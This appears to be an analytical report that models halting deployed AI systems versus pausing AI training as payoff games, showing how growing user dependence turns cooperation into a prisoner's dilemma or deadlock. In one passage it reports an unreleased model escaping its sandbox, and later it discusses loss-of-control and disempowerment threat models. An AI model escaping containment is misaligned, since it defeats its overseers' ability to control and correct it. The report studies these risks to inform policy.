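# Switching off an AI system in use versus pausing AI development: how dependence changes the payoffs

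## What halting and pausing mean, and the games used to compare them

Halting an AI system means switching off or withdrawing a system that people already use. Pausing AI development means forgoing or stopping the training of a new, more capable model while existing systems keep running. Governments and companies consider both when they fear that AI may cause serious harm. The two differ in who loses what and how soon, though public debate often fails to distinguish them.

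Suppose security officials tell a government that an AI model in daily use may be dangerous. Hospitals use it to sort scans, the tax office uses it to answer letters, and the air force uses it to plan repairs. If the government orders a halt, they all lose a working service the same day, and the losers are easy to identify. In return, the country lowers its risk of a disaster that might never have happened, and rival countries share that benefit even if they switch nothing off. Now suppose the same government must decide whether a company may start training the model's successor. Refusing would give up future income and perhaps a lead over rivals, but nobody would lose a service they already use.

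A halt therefore does more harm when users depend more on the system. Dependence here means the degree to which users would lose services, income or defence if the system stopped, given the substitutes they have.

### Four acts of restraint

A developer can stop at several points between planning a model and seeing it run inside other people's institutions.

An AI company can decline to train, as two leading companies did for a while in 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The pause was partial. The company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, but continued smaller runs and evaluations (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*).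 In November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the time that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He was referring to a halt to all AI development, but Anthropic's delay was itself a short pause in the wider sense of forgoing a new training run while existing systems stay up.

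A developer can also train a model and then not release it. Customers lose nothing, since they never had it, but the model now exists. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) explains that a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. The weights of the top openly available models take up about one terabyte, and ordinary training scatters many copies across many chips. No one yet knows how to prove to another state that every copy has been deleted, so a rival cannot treat an unreleased model as if nobody had trained it.

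A developer can withdraw a released model only if it still controls the copies. If the weights are public, anyone with a small cluster of chips can keep running them, and Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. When the developer does keep control, withdrawal can cause little disruption. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on high-stakes strategic scenarios and later repeated some of the tests to estimate margins of error. It gives none for Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro because their providers had withdrawn them by then. Most users could switch to a newer model, but researchers who needed those exact models were dependent on them, on a very small scale.

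Shutting down a model that others have built into their work may take the same technical step as an ordinary withdrawal, but it is harder on users. Their software calls the model thousands of times a day, and the staff who once did the job have left or forgotten how.

Only refusing to train a model is a pause. Withdrawing a model and shutting it down are both halts, and a halt is more disruptive the more deeply users have integrated the model into their work. Holding back a finished model is neither. As with a pause, the public loses no service, but as with a halt, the dangerous model already exists.

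### Training and inference

Training is the process that produces a model. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Anthropic put off this stage until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). In reinforcement learning, the later stage that OpenAI interrupted, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Inference means running a finished model, which happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question. A pause stops training but not inference, whereas a halt stops inference.

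According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the processors on which AI runs, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run the trained model. Inspectors enforcing a pause can therefore concentrate on large data centres, but those enforcing a halt would have to worry about small clusters too. The alternative, which Barnett describes as a last resort, is for states to power off their chips and let rival inspectors confirm it, which would also end every harmless use of those chips.

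For this reason, Barnett's own plan for international restraint bans training above a set amount of computing power but permits inference on existing systems. The plan assumes that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous. If so, continued inference makes restraint cheaper and more acceptable to voters, although investors who built data centres expecting better models would still lose money.

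The distinction between halting and pausing may become less clear. Developers can already get better results from a model by letting it work longer on a problem, without new training. A model that could automate AI research would speed up progress through inference alone. A pause on training would not stop that progress, so governments would again be considering a halt.

### Payoff tables and five games

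What a state or company gains from switching off an AI system or pausing development depends on what its rival does. Game theorists set out such situations in payoff tables. The simplest have two players, each of which either restrains itself or carries on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the customary letters for the four payoffs a player can get. If both players restrain themselves, each gets R, the reward. If both carry on, each gets P, the punishment. If only one restrains itself, it gets S, the sucker's payoff, and the other gets T, the temptation.

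A dominant strategy is a move that leaves a player better off than the alternative, whatever the other player does. An equilibrium is an outcome in which neither player can do better by changing only its own move.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the payoffs below to represent the view that states must race to build AI as capable as the best human experts. They reject this view, but the table represents it fairly. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player on the left.

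| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains itself | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Carry on | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The ordering is T > R > P > S. A side that carries on gets 4 rather than 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if its rival carries on. Carrying on is therefore dominant, so both sides do it and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against interpreting anything about the numbers except their order.

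In an assurance game, which many writers call a stag hunt, R is the best result of all and S the worst. The usual story has two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. These are the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's numbers for it, with the moves renamed:

| Assurance game | Rival restrains itself | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
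| Carry on | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In this game, each player does best by matching what it expects the other to do. There are two equilibria, joint restraint and joint carrying on. Both players prefer joint restraint but may not reach it. With these payoffs, a player should restrain itself only if it thinks the rival is at least 75 percent likely to do the same, because a 75 percent chance of 4 has the same expected value as a certain 3. A player who has no idea what the rival will do, and so gives each choice even odds, should carry on.

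Chicken has the ordering T > R > S > P. Two drivers race towards each other, and the worst result for both is that neither swerves. Restraint would take this form if one party's halt were enough to avert most of the danger. Each party would prefer that the other switch off its system, but would switch off its own rather than have both run.

In the harmony game, each player prefers restraint whatever the other does, so R > T and S > P. A government that thought its own system was likely to kill its citizens would be in this position, and would switch the system off regardless of what anyone else was doing.

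Deadlock is the reverse, usually with the ordering T > P > R > S: carrying on is dominant, and both sides also prefer joint carrying on to joint restraint. It can be hard to tell from a prisoner's dilemma because the players behave identically. The race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how close the two games can be. In one round, T is 2.4, P is 2, R is 1 and S is 0.6, which is deadlock. Over the whole race, however, reckless players run a growing risk of losing everything. Two players who always develop safely expect 59 points each, while two who never do expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. Once the chance of ruin passes about 13 percent, the expected score for reckless players falls below 59, and both would do better if both developed safely, even though neither has an incentive to do so in any single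 round.

So a description of a rivalry does not determine which game it is. Cobben and colleagues had a language model match 604 AI risks involving several actors to six standard games, and each risk fitted three games on average. Because they had told the model to match generously, this figure does not measure how often the games really overlap, but it does show how easily one set of facts supports several interpretations.

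Which game two rivals are in depends on how R compares with T when the other side restrains itself, and how S compares with P when it does not. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) build their model of two states and superintelligence around these comparisons in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. For each state, they work out how bad a loss of control must look before the state would pause alongside a pausing rival, and how bad before it would pause while the rival races on. If it looks bad enough for a joint pause but not for a lone one, the states are in an assurance game. If it looks less bad, they are in a race, and if it looks worse, they are in a harmony game.

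The two sides may have different payoffs. If carrying on is one side's dominant strategy, and the other would gladly hold back if the first did, the second side can predict that the first will carry on. It therefore carries on too, and both end up worse off than if they had both held back.

### What each game asks of an agreement

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, a study of why states sometimes cooperate with no authority above them, sets aside two of the five games, harmony and deadlock. Players in harmony cooperate without needing an agreement, while players in deadlock have no common gain to agree on. Oye advises checking whether a conflict is a deadlock before asking why the parties missed a chance to cooperate. Commentators on AI could use this advice more often, since two companies that race may simply prefer racing.

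In an assurance game, neither side wants to cheat if the other complies. Each side needs verification that the other has really stopped, and enough trust to act on what the inspectors find. This is harder with more parties. In 1967 the economist Amartya Sen distinguished the isolation problem from the assurance problem for large groups, as Hammond (2008) recounts in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. In Sen's assurance problem, a player prefers to comply only if all the others do, so doubt about one member can undo the whole arrangement.

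Verification alone cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma; the payoffs have to change. A party that is certain its rival has stopped still gains by carrying on, and the certainty makes carrying on safer. In the table above, a penalty of 2 on a party that carries on alone cuts T from 4 to 2, below the 3 for joint restraint, which makes the game an assurance game. A side payment of 2 to each party for joint restraint has the same effect by raising R from 3 to 5. Either way, the parties still have an assurance game to solve, so they still need verification.

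Repeated dealings can deter cheating as a penalty would. Suppose a party that cheats once gains 1 point in that round but loses 1 point in every later round, because its rival never restrains itself again. Restraint is the better choice if the party values each round at least half as much as the one before it. Oye argues that this works only if the parties can detect cheating and agree on what counts as cheating, and if no single round changes the payoffs of later rounds. AI makes all of these conditions harder to meet. When OpenAI held back its largest run and continued with smaller ones, a suspicious rival could have read that as restraint or as continued development. And if one training run could bring a lasting lead, there may be no later round in which to punish cheating.

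Repetition is less reliable at producing cooperation in chicken, where a player may refuse to swerve in one round to frighten the other into swerving in later ones. A credible promise to respond in kind can offset this.

Payoffs also change without anyone planning it, and Oye notes that such changes can turn one game into another. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis argued that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm and exploiting others brings little gain. A party that switches off its own AI system loses the service whatever its rival does, so both R and S fall as dependence grows. How much dependence would turn halting an AI system from an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, and would pausing development still be an assurance game at that point?

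## A worked model of how growing dependence changes the game

With numbers in the payoff table, we can calculate how much dependence it takes to change the game. The model below was made for this report as an illustration. Its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of any real danger or loss.

Two parties, which may be governments or companies, each run an AI system that many users rely on. Each decides whether to halt its system or keep running it, without knowing what the other will do. Their payoffs depend on these quantities, all for the same period, such as a year:

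- L is the switching-off loss, which a party suffers by halting its own system whatever its rival does. It grows with dependence.
- V is the competitive penalty. A party that halts alone loses V to its rival, and the rival gains V.
- H is the harm that a catastrophe would do to each party, whichever system caused it.
- p1 is the probability of a catastrophe if only one system runs, and p2 is the probability if both run.
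- q is the share of the risk that halting can remove.

### Building the payoff table

The simplest case is q = 1, in which no risk remains once both systems are off. If both parties halt, each loses only its own service, so R = −L. If both keep running, neither loses its service, but each has a p2 chance of suffering H, so P = −p2 × H. A party that runs alone gains V and has a smaller chance, p1, of suffering H, so T = V − p1 × H. A party that halts alone loses its service, loses V to its rival and still faces the risk from the rival's system, so S = −L − V − p1 × H.

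| A party's own payoff | Rival halts | Rival runs |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | −L | −L − V − p1 × H |
| Run | V − p1 × H | −p2 × H |

L appears only in the payoffs for halting, R and S, so growing dependence lowers both by the same amount and leaves T and P, the payoffs for running, unchanged.

If q is below 1, some danger remains whatever the two parties do, because thieves, for instance, might still be running stolen copies of a model. The probability of catastrophe is then (1 − q) × p2 if both parties halt, (1 − q) × p2 + q × p1 if only one runs, and p2 if both run.

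### Three comparisons that determine the game

Joint halting is stable if neither party gains by switching its system back on while the other's stays off, which means R > T. A party that switches back on recovers L and wins V, but it also brings back the risk from one running system. It will therefore stay halted if

q × p1 × H > L + V.

Both parties prefer joint halting to joint running if R > P. V plays no part here, because neither party gets ahead of the other when both do the same thing. The condition is

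q × p2 × H > L.

A party will halt even while its rival runs if S > P. A lone halt removes only the risk that the party's own system adds to the rival's, and it costs both L and V. The condition is

q × (p2 − p1) × H > L + V.

The answers to these three comparisons determine which of the five games the parties are in:

| Game | Is joint halting stable? | Will a party halt while its rival runs? | Is joint halting better than joint running? |
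|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assurance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chicken | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | No | No | Yes |
| Deadlock | No | No | No |

No other combination can occur. If one running system is dangerous enough to keep a joint halt stable, two are dangerous enough to make a joint halt better than joint running. A party that would halt alone must also prefer a joint halt, since it would lose less and the joint halt would remove more risk.

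The game is Chicken only if each party prefers to halt when its rival runs and to run when its rival halts. This requires the second system to add more risk than the first, so p2 must be more than twice p1. Two systems that fail independently never meet this condition. If each has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent, slightly less than double. The extra risk would have to come from the systems interacting, as two automated military systems might if each treated the other's moves as an attack.

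The table resembles published models of the race to develop AI. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between a cautious and an accelerated pace. Their payoffs are equivalent to those in the table with L = 0 and p1 = p2. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if V exceeds the expected harm and in an assurance game if it does not, and dependence adds L to that comparison.

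### A numerical example

Suppose H = 100, p1 = 0.10, p2 = 0.15, V = 3 and q = 1. One running system then causes an expected harm of 10 to each party, and two cause 15, so the second adds 5.

With these numbers, a party will halt while its rival runs if L + 3 is less than 5, so L must be below 2. Joint halting is stable if L + 3 is less than 10, so L must be below 7. Joint halting is better than joint running if L is below 15. The game is therefore harmony for L below 2, assurance from 2 to 7, a prisoner's dilemma from 7 to 15, and deadlock above 15. The payoffs at one point in each range are:

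| L | R (both halt) | T (run alone) | S (halt alone) | P (both run) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −7 | −14 | −15 | Harmony |
| 5 | −5 | −7 | −18 | −15 | Assurance |
| 10 | −10 | −7 | −23 | −15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 | −20 | −7 | −33 | −15 | Deadlock |

A joint halt would still leave each party better off by 5 than joint running at L = 10, but worse off by 5 at L = 20, because each would then lose more from halting than it would gain from removing the danger.

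Cooperation becomes harder well before the assurance game ends. A party in that range should halt only if it thinks the probability that its rival will halt too is at least (L − 2) / 5. That is 20 percent at L = 3, 60 percent at L = 5 and 80 percent at L = 6. A party that thinks its rival is as likely to halt as not should no longer halt once L passes 4.5. Two governments could therefore fail to agree on a halt while both are still in an assurance game, simply because growing dependence has raised how much trust they need.

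If halting removes only part of the risk, the thresholds fall. With q = 0.6, joint halting is stable only up to L = 3 and better than joint running only up to L = 9. Harmony disappears, because even a party that loses nothing by switching off its own system no longer gains by halting alone. Two parties with L = 5 would be in an assurance game if halting removed all of the risk, but they are in a prisoner's dilemma if it removes 60 percent. Their game changes from one to the other at q = 0.8.

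The game can also become chicken if the risk is divided differently between the systems. Suppose one system alone carries a risk of 0.05 rather than 0.10, while two together still carry 0.15. Joint halting is then stable only if L is below 2, but a party would halt against a running rival if L is below 7. Between 2 and 7, where the parties were in an assurance game, they now play chicken, and each wants to be the one that keeps its system. At L = 5, each gets −2 by running alone, −5 if both halt, −13 by halting alone and −15 if both run.

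The example holds V at 3 while L rises, to isolate the effect of the switching-off loss. V may well also rise with dependence, since a rival that keeps running gains more when users need the service more. If V rose by half a point for each point of L, the assurance game would end at about L = 4.7 rather than L = 7. Deadlock would still begin at L = 15, because V does not affect the comparison between joint halting and joint running.

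Since H is 100, an L of 7 is a loss equal to 7 percent of the catastrophe. Switching off a widely used system for a year could cause a loss that large or larger if the catastrophe is a week without electricity, but hardly any halt could if it is human extinction. The thresholds depend on expected harm, however, so a 10 percent chance of losing 100 counts the same as a 0.1 percent chance of losing 10,000. People who agree about how dependent a country is may disagree about which game it is in, because they disagree about p1, p2 or H.

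### The same table for a pause

The table also works for a decision about whether to train a new model, but its entries then stand for different things.

| | Halting a system in use | Pausing development |
|---|---|---|
| L | Lost services, income and defence, less what substitutes can provide | Forgone gains from the new model, less the unspent cost of training it |
| When L begins | On the day of the halt | When the new model would have been ready |
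| V | Customers or military advantage that pass to a rival still running its system | The advantage of a rival with a better model, plus the prize for being first |
| Risk that restraint removes | The danger from running the current system | The danger from training a more capable system and then running it |
| Risk that remains | The danger from any training that continues | The danger from systems already in use |
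| Effect of growing dependence | L rises | Little direct change, because existing services continue |

For a pause, L can be small or even negative, because a developer that does not train a model saves the cost of training it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI and counts this saving as part of the gain from cooperation. In its numerical example, a joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, with 0.9 coming from lower risk and 0.6 from saved development costs.

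V can be much larger for a pause than for a halt. A rival that keeps running its current system while yours is off takes your customers for a while, but one that trains the next model while you wait may gain a lead that you never make up. With the probabilities and H from the example above, q = 1, and an L of 3 for a pause, the two parties are in an assurance game if V is also 3. If the prize for being first raises V to 12, a party that trains alone gets 2, compared with −3 if both pause. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, even though nobody depends on the new model, which does not exist yet.

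A catastrophe might destroy the prize too, so it would be reasonable to multiply V by the chance of survival, as Gan does. This would cut the payoff for training alone from 2 to 0.8, which is still better than −3. Gan's own example is also a prisoner's dilemma, even though pausing saves money, because Gan sets the value of sole control of the technology so high. But Gan assumes the ordering of the payoffs and picks values to illustrate it, so the example shows only that a pause can be a prisoner's dilemma and is no evidence that a real one is.

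A pause also leaves some danger in place. Gan distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A pause stops step hazard. State hazard continues at the level of the existing models, though safety research may reduce it over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two competing AI firms, similarly assumes that if capabilities are already ahead of safety research, the danger continues during a pause until safety catches up.

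In the table, this means a lower q. If half of the risk came from systems already in use, a pause with L = 3 and V = 3 would be a prisoner's dilemma rather than an assurance game, because a party that kept to it would lose 6 to avoid an expected harm of 5. In Gan's main scenario, a pause removes more than half of the risk. The scenario divides the danger equally between state and step hazard, but much of the state hazard comes from more capable models that a pause would prevent anyone from building.

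Whether halting or pausing becomes a prisoner's dilemma first depends on how the prize for being first compares with the loss from switching off. When halting removes all of the risk and one system carries an expected harm of 10, joint restraint is stable if L + V is below 10. For a halt with V = 3, joint restraint stops being stable when growing dependence raises L to 7. A pause with L = 3 is still an assurance game at that point if its V is below 7. If its V is above 7, the pause was a prisoner's dilemma from the start, and two governments might be able to agree to switch off a lightly used system but unable to agree not to build its successor.

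L and V are interchangeable in that condition, and a larger value of either can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Only a larger L can produce deadlock, because V cancels out when both parties do the same thing. Even with a V of 12 or 50, two parties with an L of 3 would be better off if both paused, so an enforceable treaty would be worth having. Two parties that depend heavily enough on systems in use may not want any treaty.

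### When dependence leads straight to deadlock

Growing dependence does not always lead through a prisoner's dilemma. In the numerical example, the dilemma covers the values of L from 7 to 15, a range of 8. In general its width is

V + q × (p2 − p1) × H,

provided that joint halting is stable when L is zero. The two terms are the two reasons for running a system while the rival's is off. The party can win V from its rival, and it can also enjoy the safety that the rival's halt has produced, while keeping its own service.

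The dilemma disappears if neither reason applies. Suppose that V = 0 and that one running system is as dangerous as two, with p1 and p2 both at 0.15. A party whose rival has halted then gains no advantage over that rival by running. Running would also restore the full danger, so the party cannot run and still benefit from the safety of the rival's halt. It will stay halted as long as L is below 15. Joint halting is also better than joint running only while L is below 15, so the game is an assurance game up to that point and deadlock beyond it.

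This is a limiting case, but real cases may come close to it. For example, two hospital systems in different countries might run copies of the same flawed model without competing for patients. If one copy could cause the whole disaster, neither country would gain from being the only one to keep it. If they refused to switch it off, it would be because they thought the service was worth the danger. Penalties for cheating would not change their minds, but better substitutes might, or evidence that the danger was greater than they believed.

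### One very dependent party is enough

Rivals seldom depend equally on their systems. Suppose one party has an L of 10 and the other an L of 5, with the other numbers as in the main example. The more dependent party does better by running whatever its rival does: it gets −7 rather than −10 if the rival halts, and −15 rather than −23 if the rival runs. The less dependent party would do better by halting if its rival halted, getting −5 rather than −7. But because its rival will run, it runs too, getting −15 rather than −18. Joint running is the only equilibrium, though a joint halt would leave the more dependent party better off by 5 and the less dependent party better off by 10.

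The *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma, because the argument works only if the parties know enough about each other. In the ordinary dilemma, each player needs to know only its own payoffs, but here the less dependent party also has to know that its rival would not halt. If it wrongly believed that its rival's L was 5, it might halt and so lose 3. A country that could do without its AI systems therefore has good reason to find out how much its rival depends on such systems.

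The less dependent party could make the agreement work by paying the more dependent party to halt, but the result depends on when the payment is due. The more dependent party needs slightly more than 3 to prefer a joint halt to running alone, and the other party can afford this because it would gain 10 from a joint halt. But if the payment is due only when both parties halt, the less dependent party gets slightly less than −8 by halting and paying, and −7 by running its system and keeping its money, so it would run. If it must pay whenever the more dependent party halts, it can't avoid the payment by running, and joint halting becomes stable. The parties could arrange this by placing the money with a third party in advance.

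When the parties differ more in their dependence, the only equilibrium can be one in which one party halts alone. A party with an L of 1 will switch off its system whatever its rival does, since −14 is better than −15. A rival with an L of 10 will keep running, and gets −7. Roussel and colleagues find a similar outcome in their model, which they call Subversion: the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the trailing state races on in the hope of overtaking it. In their model this outcome results from a gap in capability, but a gap in dependence can have the same effect.

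### Decision-makers who count only part of the harm

H is the harm to a whole party, such as a country, but the people who decide may count only some of it. If they count 60 percent of H, each comparison comes out as it would if q were 0.6. The assurance game again ends at L = 3 and the dilemma at L = 9. The comparisons depend only on q multiplied by the counted harm, so an observer cannot tell from a party's choices whether it doubts that halting works or cares little about the victims.

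When q is low, halting does little good. But when a decision-maker ignores part of the harm, halting would do as much good as before, and a law that held it responsible for that part would restore the original thresholds.

Companies are the obvious case, since a company can lose no more than everything it owns. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster affects the two firms only by permanently ending their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms considered any of the wider social losses.

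Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm to a country, and the company running the system would bear only 20 of them. The company's expected harm from one running system is then 2, less than the V of 3 it could gain by running alone, so joint halting is not stable at any level of dependence. If the company's L is 5, it is in deadlock with its competitor. A government with the same L would be in an assurance game because it would count the full harm.

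A company may also ignore some of the loss from switching off. If a hospital has to cancel scans because a model has been switched off, the developer loses the hospital's fees and the patients bear the rest of the loss. Suppose the company bears a fifth of the loss from halting and a fifth of the harm from a catastrophe, but all of V, because the customers its competitor takes are its own. Its L is then 1 rather than 5. Joint halting is now better for the company than joint running, so it is no longer in deadlock but in a prisoner's dilemma. V matters more to companies because they bear all of it, while other people bear most of the loss and the danger.

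### Repeated play

If the parties face the same decision again and again, the threat never to halt again after a rival cheats can hold a joint halt together. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Where patience is the weight that a party gives to the next round compared with the present one, the threat works if patience is at least

(T − R) / (T − P).

At L = 10, a party that cheats gets −7 instead of −10, a gain of 3. Both parties then run in every later round, so it gets −15 instead of −10, a loss of 5 each time. The gain equals the discounted later losses when patience is 0.375. At L = 14, the gain from cheating is 7. The loss in each later round is only 1, because a joint halt is hardly better than a joint run. The patience needed is then 0.875. It reaches 1 at L = 15, where deadlock begins and no threat can sustain a joint halt.

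This requirement is harder to meet when rounds are longer. A round lasts roughly as long as it takes to discover that the other party has cheated. If that is a year, a patience of 0.875 means giving next year's payoffs seven-eighths of the weight of this year's. If the parties can discover cheating within a month, and the gains and losses per round shrink in proportion, the 0.875 applies from month to month, so a party could give next year's payoffs only a fifth of the weight of this year's and still keep to the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar effect when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if the delay before deployment is short enough, because a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

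Laboratory experiments give the theory some support. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from many experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found that people are more likely to cooperate when cooperation can be an equilibrium. In the race experiment described earlier, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants were more likely to develop unsafely after their opponent had done so, the kind of response grim trigger relies on.

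The same experiment gives a reason for caution about the thresholds. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often participants chose unsafe development, while falling behind tended to make them choose it more often. If governments behave the same way, their choices may depend more on the state of the competition than on expected harm. However, the risk threatened only the player who took it, so the experiment does not show how people respond to a shared danger.

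A more serious weakness of the formula for patience is that it treats a catastrophe as a loss of 100 after which the parties keep playing, when a real catastrophe might end the game. In the example, joint running carries a 15 percent risk in each round, so if a party punished its rival by running, a catastrophe would be more likely than not within five rounds. Both parties would have a strong reason to forgive the cheating and go back to halting, and a rival that expected forgiveness would have less to fear from cheating.

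The chance that the game ends early also makes future rounds count for less. A fixed probability of ending after each round has the same effect as impatience, as John Nash pointed out in the early 1950s. With q at 0.6, each round carries a 6 percent risk of catastrophe even if both parties halt, so a party that would otherwise give the next round a weight of 0.90 gives it about 0.85. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) concludes from this mechanism that the greater the danger of extinction, the weaker the incentive to prevent it.

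Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result. In their model, a disaster takes away all of a firm's future profits, so a more patient firm has more to lose and restraint is easier to sustain. Both effects can be real. A party that expects little future whatever it does will invest little in protecting it, but a party that could secure a long future by halting should include all of that future in H. The patience figures of 0.375 and 0.875 are therefore reliable only for disasters that both parties would survive.

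With a pause, the game can also end when one country succeeds in building the AI. In the repeated version of their model, Abraham and colleagues assume that play stops once one country has built AI that can replace human thinking in most work. They find that cooperation is easier to sustain when this is unlikely to happen in any given round. Keeping an existing system running does not end the game in this way, so the threat of retaliation should sustain a halt better than a pause, as long as the halt has not already reached deadlock.

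## The case that dependence turns halting into a prisoner's dilemma

Some writers on AI risk expect governments and companies to keep dangerous AI systems running even when they could switch them off, because too many people will need the service. Growing dependence would then turn halting into a prisoner's dilemma. The main statements of this view are about dependence rather than game theory, and each supplies a different part of the argument.

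### The view in its holders' terms

The worry is older than the AI agents now in use. By 2023, writers on AI risk were describing how people gradually come to depend on AI as they hand over tasks for convenience and lose the knowledge they would need to take them back. They expected that once AI was part of power grids or the internet, many people would rather give up an easy way to switch it off than accept a less reliable service.

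Barnett lists dependence among 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. As people build AI into the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the most noticeable downsides of restraint grow. Barnett rates this change as difficult to reverse, but rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible. Barnett also marks dependence and company influence as making each other worse, presumably because a company with many dependent customers has more political influence and can use it to keep rules from slowing adoption.

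Barnett proposes a pause that exempts existing systems, partly because people depend on them. In the payoff table, this exemption removes most of L, the loss from switching off, from the decision. But if somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett wants inspectors to monitor inference too, and a government might then have to shut down something its citizens rely on. The exemption also gives dependence time to grow. If a country stopped training for five years while its hospitals and ministries kept adopting current models, switching those models off would harm it more at the end than at the start.

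*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds competition to the argument. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Governments and markets have served human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and they will need them less as AI takes over the work. A firm that insists on strict human oversight is at a disadvantage to one that lets AI decide, and a state that relies on people for defence or regulation may fall behind one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues expect competitors to displace anyone who resists. Each firm or state therefore benefits from adopting AI, and if they all end up worse off for it, adoption is itself a prisoner's dilemma.

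*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), an analysis of how safeguards could fail, deals directly with switching a system off. It points out that an organisation may have the legal authority to stop a system and physical access to the machines, yet find it hard to act because it has no workable alternative. For Sienicki and Sienicki, what matters is whether people could take back a delegated task in practice, whatever their formal rights. They name dependence as one of six factors that affect whether an intervention can succeed, but they do not measure it or think that paralysis is inevitable.

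*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through safety engineering. STPA is a hazard analysis method used to identify unsafe situations, including those in which the people in charge of a system fail to take a necessary action. In one of the paper's scenarios, they know they should take an AI system offline but are unwilling to. They may need the revenue, or a critical service may rely on the system. Powerful investors may resist, or the people in charge may have staked so much of their reputation on the project that they cannot admit it has gone wrong.

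### How dependence accumulates

Dependence deepens when people reorganise their work around a system. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes this happening in software engineering. Programmers traditionally keep requirements, designs, code and tests as lasting records that a person has approved. AI agents produce plans, notes and trial versions of code, and overwrite or discard many of them. Specifications become instructions for the agents, and company guidelines become machine-readable rules. If the agents stopped, programmers would have to take over code they had not written, with fewer records of why it was written that way. However, the paper describes where the profession is heading and does not measure how hard it would be to go back.

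Staff and skills can disappear before an AI system is able to replace them. Firms and individuals stop paying for training in tasks they expect AI to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Fewer people then learn the work, so employers need AI more, which confirms the original expectation.

Alternatives outside an organisation can disappear too. A hospital that wants to stop using AI to read scans could send them to a firm that employs human readers, but only if such a firm is still in business. Kulveit and colleagues expect network effects to add to the pressure to keep using AI. When much of public discussion and social life passes through AI systems, a person who avoids them loses contact with others. Some activities may also become as hard to manage without AI as a court case is without a lawyer.

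Investors and governments may also come to rely on income from AI. A pause would hurt investors who built data centres for better models, while a halt would hurt firms whose business relies on today's models. Only lost future income belongs in L, because the money already spent on data centres is gone whether or not they run. Kulveit and colleagues foresee governments funded mainly by taxes on AI profits. A halt would cut such a government's revenue just when it needed money to restore services by hand.

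Users may resist a halt for personal reasons as well. Barnett expects people who have AI companions and assistants to oppose restraint, though anger over lost jobs could offset their opposition. AI companies already lobby against regulation, and a halt would give them and their customers a shared reason to oppose it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of theories of gradual disempowerment, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, dependence might level off while enough people could still do the work themselves. But dependence could also keep growing for years without better models, because most organisations take a long time to adopt existing ones.

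### What endoscopists lost

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which endoscopists use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

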